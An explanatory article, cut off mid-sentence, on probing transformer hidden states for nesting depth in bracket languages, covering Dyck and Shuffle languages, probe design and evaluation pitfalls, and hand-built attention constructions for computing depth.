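# Probing transformers for stack depth: what a probe's accuracy shows about a model's internal structure

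## Bracket languages, stack depth and a transformer's hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the input that the network itself never had to output. Probing is part of interpretability research, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and the property can be anything that has a label, such as a word's part of speech. Nesting depth, the number of brackets still open at a given point in a string, is a particularly clear example because anyone can check it by counting.

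### Four kinds of bracket language

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. Dyck-1 is the set of correctly nested strings with one type of bracket. The string `(()())` belongs to it and `())(` does not, although both contain as many closing brackets as opening ones. To test a string, we can read it from left to right, adding 1 for every opening bracket and subtracting 1 for every closing bracket. The string is in Dyck-1 if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero. The string `())(` fails at its third symbol, where the total is −1.

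That running total is the depth. For `(()())` it goes as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The count includes the current symbol, so a closing bracket's depth is one lower than that of the opening bracket it matches. The opening bracket at position 2 has depth 2, and the matching closing bracket at position 3 has depth 1.

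Dyck-k allows k types of bracket and requires each closing bracket to match the most recent unclosed bracket. With round and square brackets, `[()]` is in Dyck-2 and `([)]` is not. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) introduced Dyck-(k,m), which limits the nesting depth to m. `[()]` is in Dyck-(2,2), but `[(())]` is not, because it reaches depth 3. They added the limit because people rarely nest clauses more than three deep.

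Shuffle-k drops the rule that brackets of different types must nest properly. Its strings interleave k one-type strings, each of which only has to balance by itself. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, give `([)]` as a member of Shuffle-2, since its round brackets form `()` and its square brackets form `[]`. Their example of a non-member is `])[(`, which closes brackets before opening them.

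### Counters and stacks

A counter holds one whole number, which here goes up or down by one at a time. A stack holds a list in which items can be added (pushed) or removed (popped) only at the top. The standard way to check a Dyck-k string is to push every opening bracket onto a stack and, at every closing bracket, pop the top item and compare the two types. The string fails if the types differ, if there is nothing to pop, or if anything remains at the end. The depth is the number of items on the stack, which is why researchers call it stack depth.

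With one type of bracket, every item on the stack is the same, so only the stack's length carries information, and a counter can replace the stack. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines a one-counter machine as a stack machine with a single stack symbol. Dyck-1 needs one counter, and Shuffle-k needs k because each bracket type has its own depth.

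Counting open brackets is not enough when different types must nest properly. The beginnings `([` and `[(` both have depth 2, with one round and one square bracket open, so all their counts agree. In Dyck-2, however, the only closing bracket that can come next is `]` after the first and `)` after the second, because it depends on the order of the open brackets, which counts don't record. This loss of information grows quickly with depth. At depth 10, two types of bracket give 1,024 possible lists of open brackets but only 11 possible pairs of counts. With k types, there are k^m possible lists at depth m. Hewitt and colleagues prove that any network that reads a string once and carries forward a fixed-size memory needs memory proportional to m log k to distinguish those lists.

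Trained networks show this difference too. Suzgun and colleagues trained very small LSTMs (recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a running memory) and tested them on strings longer than any in training. Over ten runs, the median network got between 98 and 100 percent of strings right on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-6. On Dyck-2, the best of the ten got only 1.46 percent right.

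### From token to hidden state

A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its input at once, rather than keeping a running memory of this kind. Tokens are the units into which the input is divided, and here each bracket is one token. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, probed networks whose vectors have 64 numbers, while those in commercial models have thousands.

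The transformer first looks up the learned vector for each token's symbol, and in most designs it adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. At this stage every `)` has the same symbol vector, whether it is at depth 0 or depth 5.

Next comes attention, which forms a weighted average over tokens. For the third token in a string, the network computes a weight for each of the first three tokens, and the output is

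a₃ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

Each v is a linear transformation of a token's current vector. The network also computes the weights from these vectors. It derives a "query" from the third token and a "key" from each of the three, takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A mask gives later tokens no weight. An attention block usually computes several such averages, called heads, each with its own learned transformations, and adds up their results.

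The third step is a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. An attention block and a feed-forward block make up a layer, and a large model has dozens of layers. Most models also rescale the vectors along the way.

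Neither block replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. After one layer, the third token therefore holds

h₃ = symbol vector + position vector + attention output + feed-forward output,

and every further layer adds two more terms. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. The value of the sum for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state, and hidden states are what a probe takes as its input. Many papers, Tiwari and colleagues' among them, call the hidden state an "embedding". Elhage and colleagues avoid that word because it suggests a vector that describes only the present token, whereas the residual stream often carries information about other tokens as well.

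A token's position gives a little information about its depth, since in Dyck-1 the depth is odd at odd positions and even at even ones. The rest depends on which brackets came earlier, and attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. Because of the causal mask, a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, and these tokens determine the depth.

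The network's linear output layer gives each symbol in the vocabulary a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries in the last layer's hidden state.

### Predicting the legal next symbols

An ordinary language model turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Most work on small bracket models uses a variant that Gers and Schmidhuber introduced in 2001 for recurrent networks, in which the network predicts, after every token, all the symbols that may legally come next. The correct answer has one entry per symbol, which is 1 if the symbol is legal and 0 if it isn't. The network converts each score to a value between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "legal". Researchers train the network on valid strings only, and usually count a string as correct only if the predicted set is right at every position.

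*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) gives the rule for which symbols can come next in a Dyck language. Every opening bracket is legal if the depth is below the ceiling, or at any depth if there is no ceiling. The closing bracket that matches the top of the stack is legal if the depth is above zero, and an end marker is legal if the depth is zero. Some set-ups omit the end marker, which changes little because it is legal exactly when no closing bracket is.

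The same string can have different correct answers in different languages. After the first two symbols of `([])`, Dyck-2 allows only `]` as a closing bracket, while Shuffle-2 allows both `]` and `)`. What the network has to work out therefore depends on the language:

| Language | What the correct answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | whether the depth is zero |
| Shuffle-k | for each type, whether its own depth is zero |
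| Dyck-k | whether the depth is zero, and the type of the top bracket |
| Dyck-(k,m) | the same, and whether the depth has reached m |

This table does not include the exact depth. In Dyck-1, the correct answer is the same at depth 3 as at depth 7. A recurrent network would still have to distinguish the two depths, because its memory is its only record of the tokens it has read, and the answers would differ after three more closing brackets. A transformer does not need to carry that distinction forward, because at each new token it can attend to all the earlier ones and recompute whether the depth is zero.

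Bhattamishra and colleagues tested some transformers that had no position vectors. When such a network receives `(((`, all three tokens start from the same vector, and an average of identical vectors is the same whatever the attention weights are. The three hidden states are therefore identical, and no probe could tell them apart, although the depths are 1, 2 and 3. Yet the best of these networks predicted every set of legal next symbols correctly on Dyck-1 strings of up to 150 symbols, after training on strings of at most 50. The same design must fail when the depth is limited to a maximum of 2 or more, because the network has to detect when a run of opening brackets has reached the limit. Perfect performance on Dyck-1 therefore does not guarantee that every hidden state contains the depth.

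Training a network to predict legal sets requires only valid strings, whereas training it to judge whether a whole string is valid also requires invalid ones. Altabaa and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose invalid strings that no shortcut can catch. A network that gets every legal set right can also decide validity, because a string is valid if each symbol was legal when it arrived and the end marker is legal after the last one. Bhattamishra and colleagues add that constant guessing scores 50 percent on a balanced yes-or-no test and close to nothing on legal sets. The second figure is too low for Dyck-1. Altabaa and colleagues calculate that, for long strings of a fixed length drawn uniformly, one unchanging answer is right about a quarter of the time, because it fits every string whose depth returns to zero only at the end.

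### Why brackets, and what a probe could show

Formal languages are useful for probing because the correct value of the property is known at every token. A few lines of code can label millions of brackets with their depth, without error. This is rarely possible in natural language, where a word's depth depends on the theory of grammar used and the labels come from human annotators or from software that makes mistakes. If a probe does badly on such labels, the labels, the probe or the model may be at fault, and it can be difficult to tell which, whereas with brackets the labels can be ruled out.

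Real sentences and computer programs can also contain nested pairs, as bracket strings do. In "the dogs that the girl feeds bark", the pair "girl … feeds" sits inside the pair "dogs … bark". Chomsky and Schützenberger showed in 1959 that every context-free language, a broad class that covers much of the syntax of programming languages, can be obtained from a Dyck language by filtering its strings with a simple pattern and relabelling the symbols. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, call Dyck a useful sandbox for similar reasons. But a result about a one-layer network trained on brackets need not hold for a large model trained on text.

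Although the correct stack depth is known at every token, a probe that predicts it accurately can be interpreted in several ways. Tiwari and colleagues found that probes could predict stack depth from the hidden states of small transformers with high accuracy. They concluded that the models learn stack-like representations, but stated that they were making no claim about whether the models use them. High accuracy might mean that the transformer computed the depth, or only that the probe computed it from other information in the hidden state. The accuracy might be a result of training, or an untrained network might give it too. The model might represent the full stack or only its depth, and the depth might or might not be encoded along a single direction in the hidden state. The output layer might also ignore the depth.

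## How a probe reads depth from a layer

A probing experiment involves two models, the network under study and the probe, each with its own training data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, introduces a notation that Tiwari and colleagues later applied to brackets. The network is a function f that maps an input x to an output ŷ, and f_l(x) stands for its hidden states after layer l. The probe is a second function g that maps those hidden states to a guess ẑ at some property z. The researcher trains g on part of a probing dataset D_P and tests it on the rest. The resulting score is written PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where D_O is the network's own training data, because it depends on the probe, the network and both datasets.

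For stack depth, x is a bracket string and z is the depth at one token. Running the network on `(()())` gives six hidden states, and counting the unclosed brackets at each token gives six depths, so this string adds six pairs to the dataset: (h₁, 1), (h₂, 2), (h₃, 1), (h₄, 2), (h₅, 1) and (h₆, 0). Tiwari and colleagues built their dataset from 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 brackets and kept 2,000 of them for testing. For Shuffle-k, they trained k separate probes on the same hidden states, one for each bracket type.

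Training a probe changes the probe's weights but not the network's. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and say the probes must not influence the network. Researchers can therefore compute the network's hidden states once and save them. With one image-recognition network, Alain and Bengio could read about 6,000 saved examples per second, compared with 100 when they ran the network each time.

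### Depth as a class or as a number

The usual probe treats each depth as a separate class. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, writes it as

g(h) = Wh + b,

where h is a hidden state with d entries, W is a matrix with one row per depth, and b holds one constant per depth. Each row gives a score for its depth, which is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, and the probe's guess is the depth with the highest score. With 64 entries and depths from 0 to 10, the probe has 11 × 65 = 715 numbers to learn.

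To train the probe, we turn its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The loss for one token is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct depth. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. For a linear probe this loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Alain and Bengio cite the lack of convexity as a drawback of probes with several layers.

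However, there may be no best set of weights. If some set already classifies every training token correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss further. *RAPTOR* (2026), which proposes a way of fitting such probes, notes that this often happens with language models because their hidden states have many entries and the labelled examples are few. Adding a penalty on the squared weights solves the problem, but the penalty's strength matters. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that too strong a penalty cut the accuracy at one layer from 97.8 to 41.8 percent.

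Ridge regression treats depth as a number instead. The probe computes ẑ = w·h + b, with a single weight vector w, and training minimises

Σ(z − ẑ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This needs no gradual training. If the rows of H are the hidden states and z lists the depths, both with their averages subtracted, the solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀz, the standard formula that *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, also gives. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, set λ to 1 for their depth probe.

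Mistakes are scored differently for the two probes. For a token at depth 3, guesses of 4 and 9 are equally wrong under classification accuracy, but their squared errors are 1 and 36.

### How many classes can read a single scale

A classifier with eleven scores, one for each depth, needs only one piece of information from the hidden state. Suppose a direction u in the hidden state h carries a value, s = u·h, close to the depth. Let the row of W for depth c be c times u, and let its constant be −c²/2. The score for depth c is then c·s − c²/2. For s = 1.8, the scores are as follows.

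| Depth c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

Depth 2 has the highest score. The rule always selects the whole number nearest to s, because

c·s − c²/2 = s²/2 − (s − c)²/2.

The term s²/2 is the same for every depth, so the depth closest to s gets the highest score. The probe's guess changes from c to c + 1 when s passes c + ½. Multiplying all the scores by 20 would not change the guess, but it would raise the probability of depth 2 from 0.40 to more than 0.99, which is why training without a penalty on weight size favours larger and larger weights.

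Changing the constants moves the boundaries, so s only has to rise with depth and need not be close to it. If s were 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 at depths 0 to 3, a classifier could be right every time. But ridge regression has to fit a straight line, and the best line for those four points predicts depths of −0.2, 1.4, 2.2 and 2.6.

A network could also represent each depth with its own direction. The classifier would decode depth just as well in that case, and so would ridge regression, by giving the direction for depth c a weight of c. A perfect score from either probe therefore doesn't show whether the network represents depth along a single direction or uses a separate direction for each depth.

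### Choices that change the score

Software does not always return the actual hidden state after layer l. For the Pythia models, a family of open transformers, a widely used library returns a list of hidden states whose last entry has already gone through a final rescaling step. Jiang also studied Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, whose layers return their own output and the earlier running sum separately. Someone who saves only the running sum gets a vector one layer out of date. In Jiang's measurements, that vector differed from the correct one by 31 percent in the middle of the network and by over 90 percent at either end.

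Probing every layer of a 24-layer network also gives 24 chances of a good result. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, chooses the layer using part of the training data, so the test data don't influence the choice. Barenholtz also repeats the comparison with every vector reduced to 300 numbers, because a probe's score tends to rise with the number of inputs. With brackets, there may be no single best layer. In the networks Jiang trained, probe accuracy reached 100 percent at two to four consecutive layers, and the "best" layer varied with the random seed. Jiang therefore names the earliest layer within half a point of the maximum.

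The training and test data should be split by string, not by token. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their history, and their depths differ by exactly one. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can do well by recognising the string. Jiang assigns whole strings to one set or the other before breaking them into tokens. Some overlap remains, because under the causal mask two strings that begin alike have identical hidden states until they diverge. The first four brackets of a Dyck-1 string can form only six sequences, so most early tokens in a test set will have exact copies in a large training set.

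When the entries of a hidden state differ greatly in scale, a penalty on squared weights treats them unequally, because an entry that barely varies needs a large weight to have any effect. Many researchers therefore standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ. Both *RAPTOR* and Jiang compute the mean and σ from the training data alone, so that no information leaks from the test data. Sharma and colleagues did not standardise. Applying a standardised probe to the original hidden state requires dividing each weight by its entry's σ, so a weight of 1 on an entry with a σ of 0.01 becomes 100. This conversion leaves the predictions unchanged, but it matters to anyone who later wants to delete the probe's direction from the network.

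Some depths are usually more common than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tokens are at depth 0, 50 at depth 1 and 50 at depth 2. A probe that always predicts 0 has an accuracy of 90 percent, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies at each depth, is only 33 percent. Real code is about this uneven. Jiang counted open brackets in Python functions and found only 7 of 16 possible label values in 2,000 chunks of text. A probe on Pythia-160M's input layer already classified 86 percent of tokens correctly, and across these experiments overall and balanced accuracy differed by up to 55 percentage points.

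Regression needs other measures, such as R² and Pearson's r. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean depth. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for a probe that does worse than guessing the mean. Pearson's r measures only how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, whatever its slope. If the true depths are 4, 6 and 8 and the probe predicts 2, 3 and 4, r is 1 while R² is −2.6.

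Sharma and colleagues probed for depth in a transformer trained on Dyck-(20,10). On strings like those in training, the probe had an r of 0.67 and an R² of 0.44. When they fitted it on strings no deeper than 4 and tested it on strings that reached at least 8, r fell to 0.38, but R² fell to −1.00, with a typical error of about four levels. They report r as their main measure because the average depth shifts from about 1 to about 5 between the two sets, which inflates the squared error. That choice is reasonable for testing whether deeper tokens tend to get higher predictions, but a probe that is off by four levels does not recover the depth.

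### Accuracy layer by layer

Researchers often train a separate probe at every layer and plot the scores against the layer number. Alain and Bengio did this with ResNet-50, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Their probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99 percent on the raw image to 94 percent after the first block and 31 percent after the last.

A linear probe's accuracy can rise from layer to layer in an image model even though no layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked. The pixels already determine the answer, but a weighted sum cannot extract it from them until later layers rearrange the information. With a bracket string, accuracy can also rise because attention brings each token new information about the brackets before it.

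Jiang's four-layer networks show how much a profile depends on the task. The scores below are rescaled so that 0 is random guessing among the possible labels and 1 is perfect accuracy. The parity task is to tell whether the number of 1s so far in a binary string is odd or even.

| Network and task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Dyck-2 depth | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
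| Mamba, Dyck-2 depth | 0.811 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LSTM, Dyck-2 depth | 0.732 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transformer, parity | 0.106 | 0.394 | 0.659 | 0.999 |

A probe can read depth from the transformer after one layer, but it can read parity only after all four. Jiang trained these networks to output depth, so a high score at the last layer is expected, and how early the high score appears is more informative. The scores also look better than they should because their zero point assumes that a guesser is right 1 time in 11 (about 9 percent), when knowing only a token's position is enough to be right 24 percent of the time.

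Each layer gets its own probe, so two layers can have equal scores even if depth lies along a different direction in each. The network may also use depth at a different layer from the one where it first becomes readable.

### From word vectors to diagnostic classifiers

The earliest studies that fit Belinkov's framework date from 2015 and concern word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) trained classifiers on such vectors in several languages to evaluate them in more detail than the usual tests of word similarity. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) used regression to recover facts of the kind found in databases, such as a country's population. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016)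 extended the approach to vectors for whole sentences.

Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes for image networks in the same year, partly to find faults. They built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. The network learned its task, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped half.

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to find out which of two procedures a network was following. The network's task was to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as `(5 − ((2 − 3) + 7))`, made up of whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and a pair of brackets around every operation. It read one symbol at a time and had to give the value at the end.

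One way to do this, the recursive strategy, is to work out each bracket separately. At every opening bracket the procedure puts the result so far and the pending sign on a stack, and it retrieves them when the bracket closes. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It has no need to store earlier results, but it still needs a stack of signs, because a minus in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside. The two strategies hold different values along the way:

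| After reading | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | last bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive result | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Cumulative result | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network that learns how much of its memory to overwrite at each step. Each had a hidden state of 15 values. The training expressions contained 1, 2, 4, 5 or 7 numbers, and the test expressions contained up to 9. Most of the GRUs handled the new lengths, although their errors grew as the expressions got longer.

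The researchers then trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, on the best GRU to predict the values that each strategy would hold after every symbol. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated with the cumulative results at r = 0.95 and with the recursive results at 0.52. Another probe predicted whether the cumulative strategy would currently be adding or subtracting. It was right at least 98 percent of the time for expressions of up to five numbers, and 93 percent of the time for nine.

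Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy, but they also reported two mismatches. The probes did very well on expressions that branch to the left, such as `(((5 − 2) − 3) − 7)`, and poorly on ones that branch to the right, such as `(5 − (2 − (3 − 7)))`. If the GRU followed this strategy exactly, we would expect the opposite, because the first expression requires recovering an earlier sign after each closing bracket, while in the second all the brackets close after the last number, when the stack no longer matters. The probes' predictions also drifted a little at every symbol, although the true running total changes only when a number arrives.

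Comparing two hypotheses on the same hidden states with the same kind of probe is more informative than a single high score, because a probe that could extract almost anything would have done well on both. The GRU could still be using a third strategy that resembles the cumulative one, or storing recursive results in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The researchers also did not alter the hidden states, so they did not directly test whether the GRU's answer depends on the running total.

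### What researchers have inferred from good accuracy

Belinkov reviews the conclusions that early papers drew from successful probes and finds that many of these papers do not define their terms. Some took accuracy as a measure of the *quality* of a network's representations. Others wrote of *readability*, meaning that the network stores the property in a form that a classifier can recover, or of *extractability*, which Belinkov uses to mean how easily a probe can extract the property. Hupkes and colleagues went furthest by treating probes as evidence of how the network solves its task, which implies that it *uses* the property. They were more careful about complex probes, warning that these might infer features "that are not actually used by the network".

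Hupkes and colleagues wrote that a probe's low accuracy suggests the information is absent from the hidden state. Adi and colleagues cautioned that the information may be present but not encoded in a useful way.

If a probe predicts stack depth correctly on new strings, that probe can read depth from that layer. Belinkov thinks that absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to support, but that suitable controls can show how easily a property can be extracted from one representation compared with another. To find out whether the network uses the property, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe what happens to its output.

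## How attention can compute nesting depth

The information a probe can read from a hidden state depends on what the network has computed by that layer. For stack depth, we can work out by hand what a transformer could compute. An attention head produces an average rather than a running total like depth, but an average of the right values is closely related to depth.

### Depth divided by length

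Suppose that a head's queries and keys are all zero. Every attention score is then zero, so each of the t tokens so far gets the same weight, 1/t. If the head's value is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, its output at token t is

a = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ)/t = (openings − closings)/t = d/t,

where d is the depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues used this ratio to prove that a transformer can recognise Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k. In their network for Dyck-1, each token's vector has two entries, which are +1 and −1 for an opening bracket and −1 and +1 for a closing one. The head therefore outputs both d/t and −d/t, and the feed-forward block replaces whichever is negative with zero. The first entry is positive as long as some bracket is open. The second is positive only if the string has closed more brackets than it opened, which makes it invalid. For Shuffle-k, the network has a separate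 pair of entries for each type of bracket.

The ratio does not determine the depth, as two prefixes show.

| Prefix | Openings | Closings | Depth | Tokens | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()` | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| `((()()()(` | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1/3 |

The rest of the hidden state may not help a probe recover depth either. In a one-layer network without position vectors, attention weights depend only on the tokens' symbols, so a head's output depends only on the current symbol and the proportion of opening brackets so far. Two tokens with the same symbol and the same proportion therefore have identical hidden states, whatever weights the network has learned. For example, the last tokens of `(()` and `(((()()()` have depths 1 and 3, but no probe on that network could tell them apart.

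The ratio shows whether the depth is zero, which is all a network needs to know to predict the legal next symbols in Dyck-1. But the gap between the ratios for depth 0 and depth 1 shrinks as the string gets longer. At depth 1, the ratio is about 0.02 at token 51 and less than 0.007 at token 151. A feed-forward block computes a continuous function, so its output has to ramp from "zero" to "not zero" rather than jump. As Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformers, the ramp has to be steep enough for the longest string, so getting a plain yes or no from such a network requires fixing a maximum length in advance.

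Their method for checking a whole Dyck-1 string adds a second layer of averaging. For the invalid string `())(`, the ratios at the four tokens are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The last ratio is zero, as it would be for a valid string, so the feed-forward block records the size of any negative ratio, here 1/3 at the third token. A second uniform head then averages these records. At the last token the average is 1/12, and any value above zero means the string is invalid.

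Trained networks can learn the same calculation. Bhattamishra and colleagues examined the smallest of their networks that handled long Shuffle-2 strings well. Its attention weights were uniform, and its value vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. Different entries of its attention output tracked the depth-to-length ratios of the two bracket types, with a correlation of about 0.99. Networks without position vectors did best on long strings. After training on strings of at most 50 brackets, they got 93 percent of Shuffle-2 strings of 101 to 150 brackets right, compared with 63 percent for networks with ordinary position vectors. Tiwari and colleagues used the same training details for the networks they probed, so their probes may have relied at least partly on this ratio.

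### From the ratio to the exact depth

To turn d/t into d, a network has to multiply by t, so it needs to know the token's position. A feed-forward block can do this for strings up to some length N. Suppose that the hidden state contains an entry pᵢ for every position i, equal to 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. We give the block one hidden unit per position, which computes

max(0, i·a − N(1 − pᵢ)).

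For valid strings, a is at most 1, so i·a is at most N, and every unit except the one for the current position t outputs zero. That unit outputs t·a, which is the depth. When a is 1/3, for example, the output is 1 at token 3 and 3 at token 9. The design doesn't work beyond position N because there are no units for those tokens.

Layer normalisation offers a way around the length limit. This is the rescaling step in most transformers, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose that a second uniform head has a value of 1 on the first token and 0 on all others. Its output is 1/t, and the network can combine it with the ratio into the vector (d/t, 1/t, −d/t, −1/t). The entries have a mean of zero, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1/t that they share:

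(d/t, 1/t, −d/t, −1/t) → √(2/(d² + 1)) · (d, 1, −d, −1).

The normalised entries depend only on the depth. For the two prefixes in the table, normalisation changes the first two entries from (1/3, 1/3) to (1, 1) and from (1/3, 1/9) to (1.34, 0.45). Each depth has its own angle, so the depths lie along an arc rather than a straight line. An ordinary transformer normalises the whole hidden state at once, which would mix in the size of all the other entries, so Yang and colleagues add a linear step to isolate these four.

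A special symbol at the start of the string makes the first token easy to recognise. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found that attention networks with a start symbol handled longer and deeper strings. On long Dyck-2 strings their accuracy was 58.82 percent, while networks without the symbol failed completely. Part of the reason may be that the symbol gives the network an easy way to compute 1/t. It also gives a head somewhere to attend when no bracket is open.

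### Finding the top of the stack

With several bracket types, the network also has to know which bracket must close next. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, built a two-layer network that does this for Dyck-(k,m). Its first layer computes d/t, and the feed-forward block and layer normalisation turn that into the pair (cos θ, sin θ), where

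θ = arctan(d/(m + 2 − d)).

With a maximum depth of 2, the angles for depths 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 18 and 45 degrees. The dot product of two such pairs is 1 if the depths are equal and smaller if they differ. Attention scores are dot products, so a head can use these pairs to attend to tokens at a particular depth. A single number would not work as well, because multiplying the current depth by each earlier depth would give the deepest tokens the highest scores.

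The second layer uses the fact that the top of the stack is always the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current one. From the current token, the score for an earlier token j is

20m² × (dot product of the two pairs) + j/n + 2oⱼ,

where n is the length of the string and oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term favours tokens at the same depth, the second favours recent ones, and the third favours opening brackets. At the third token of `[()]`, with a maximum depth of 2, the scores are as follows.

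| Token | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `[` | 1 | 80 + 0.25 + 2 = 82.25 |
| `(` | 2 | 71.55 + 0.50 + 2 = 74.05 |
| `)` | 1 | 80 + 0.75 + 0 = 80.75 |

The square bracket has the highest score, so the head copies its type and the output layer can predict `]`. The construction assumes that the head puts all its attention weight on the token with the highest score. Ordinary softmax would put about 82 percent on the square bracket here, and larger queries would bring that closer to 100.

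Each hidden state in this network holds a depth and, after the second layer, the type of one earlier bracket. No state holds the whole list of open brackets, because attention can retrieve information from the other tokens. The number of entries per token therefore grows only with log k, rather than with m log k as in a recurrent network. However, the numbers in the transformer need more digits as strings get longer, because it has to distinguish more positions. Hand-built networks like this one are also useful for checking whether a probe works, because we know what every entry stands for.

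Yao and colleagues point out that their design fits earlier observations by Ebrahimi and colleagues, who found that the second layer of trained two-layer networks often put nearly all its attention on the top of the stack, though less regularly at greater depths.

Two studies give some evidence on how easily transformers learn to track a limited depth. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 tokens. With at least two layers, the networks were almost perfect on new strings of the same lengths. On strings up to twice as long, only the networks that received each token's position i as the single number i/6000 stayed almost perfect. Bhattamishra and colleagues had much less success with one type of bracket and a maximum depth of 2. Their transformers with position vectors got 74.6 percent of strings right at the trained lengths and 3.1 percent at longer ones.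 However, their scoring was stricter, since it required every set of legal symbols to be correct, so the networks also had to detect when the depth had reached its maximum. Yao and colleagues scored only the predicted closing brackets, which depend on the top of the stack.

### Matching brackets without computing depth

A transformer can also process nested brackets without computing their depth. In another construction by Yao and colleagues, the network cancels matching pairs from the inside out. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. If it forms a pair with one of them, the feed-forward block marks both as matched, and later layers skip them. In `()[()]`, both round pairs cancel in the first layer and the square pair cancels in the second.

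The layer in which a pair cancels depends on how many levels are inside it, not on how many surround it. The first round bracket and the square bracket both have depth 1, yet they cancel in different layers. This network needs m layers to cancel all the pairs and one more to check that nothing remains. It attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so it is better suited to checking complete strings than to predicting the next symbol. But its method is another way to do a bracket task correctly without storing the depth.

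### A nesting circuit in a model of Python code

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI traced a similar averaging calculation in a transformer trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They forced most of the weights to be zero during training, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Each component then connects to few others, which makes it easier to follow a calculation through the model.

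One of their tasks was to close a Python list. After a flat list such as `[1, 2, 3` the model should predict `]`, and after a nested one such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4` it should predict `]]`. The researchers searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average value. They then worked out by hand what the remaining components did.

The vector for an opening square bracket has non-zero values in three entries, or channels, of the residual stream. An attention head combines these three channels into a bracket detector. The head's attention scores are almost the same for every token, so it averages the detector over the whole context. It writes the result to a single channel, number 1249, where a larger value means a deeper list.

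A second head, two layers later, applies a threshold to that value. It has an attention sink, a constant term in the softmax that takes up weight but contributes no output. If there were only one token to attend to, with score s, its weight would be

eˢ/(eˢ + eᵇ),

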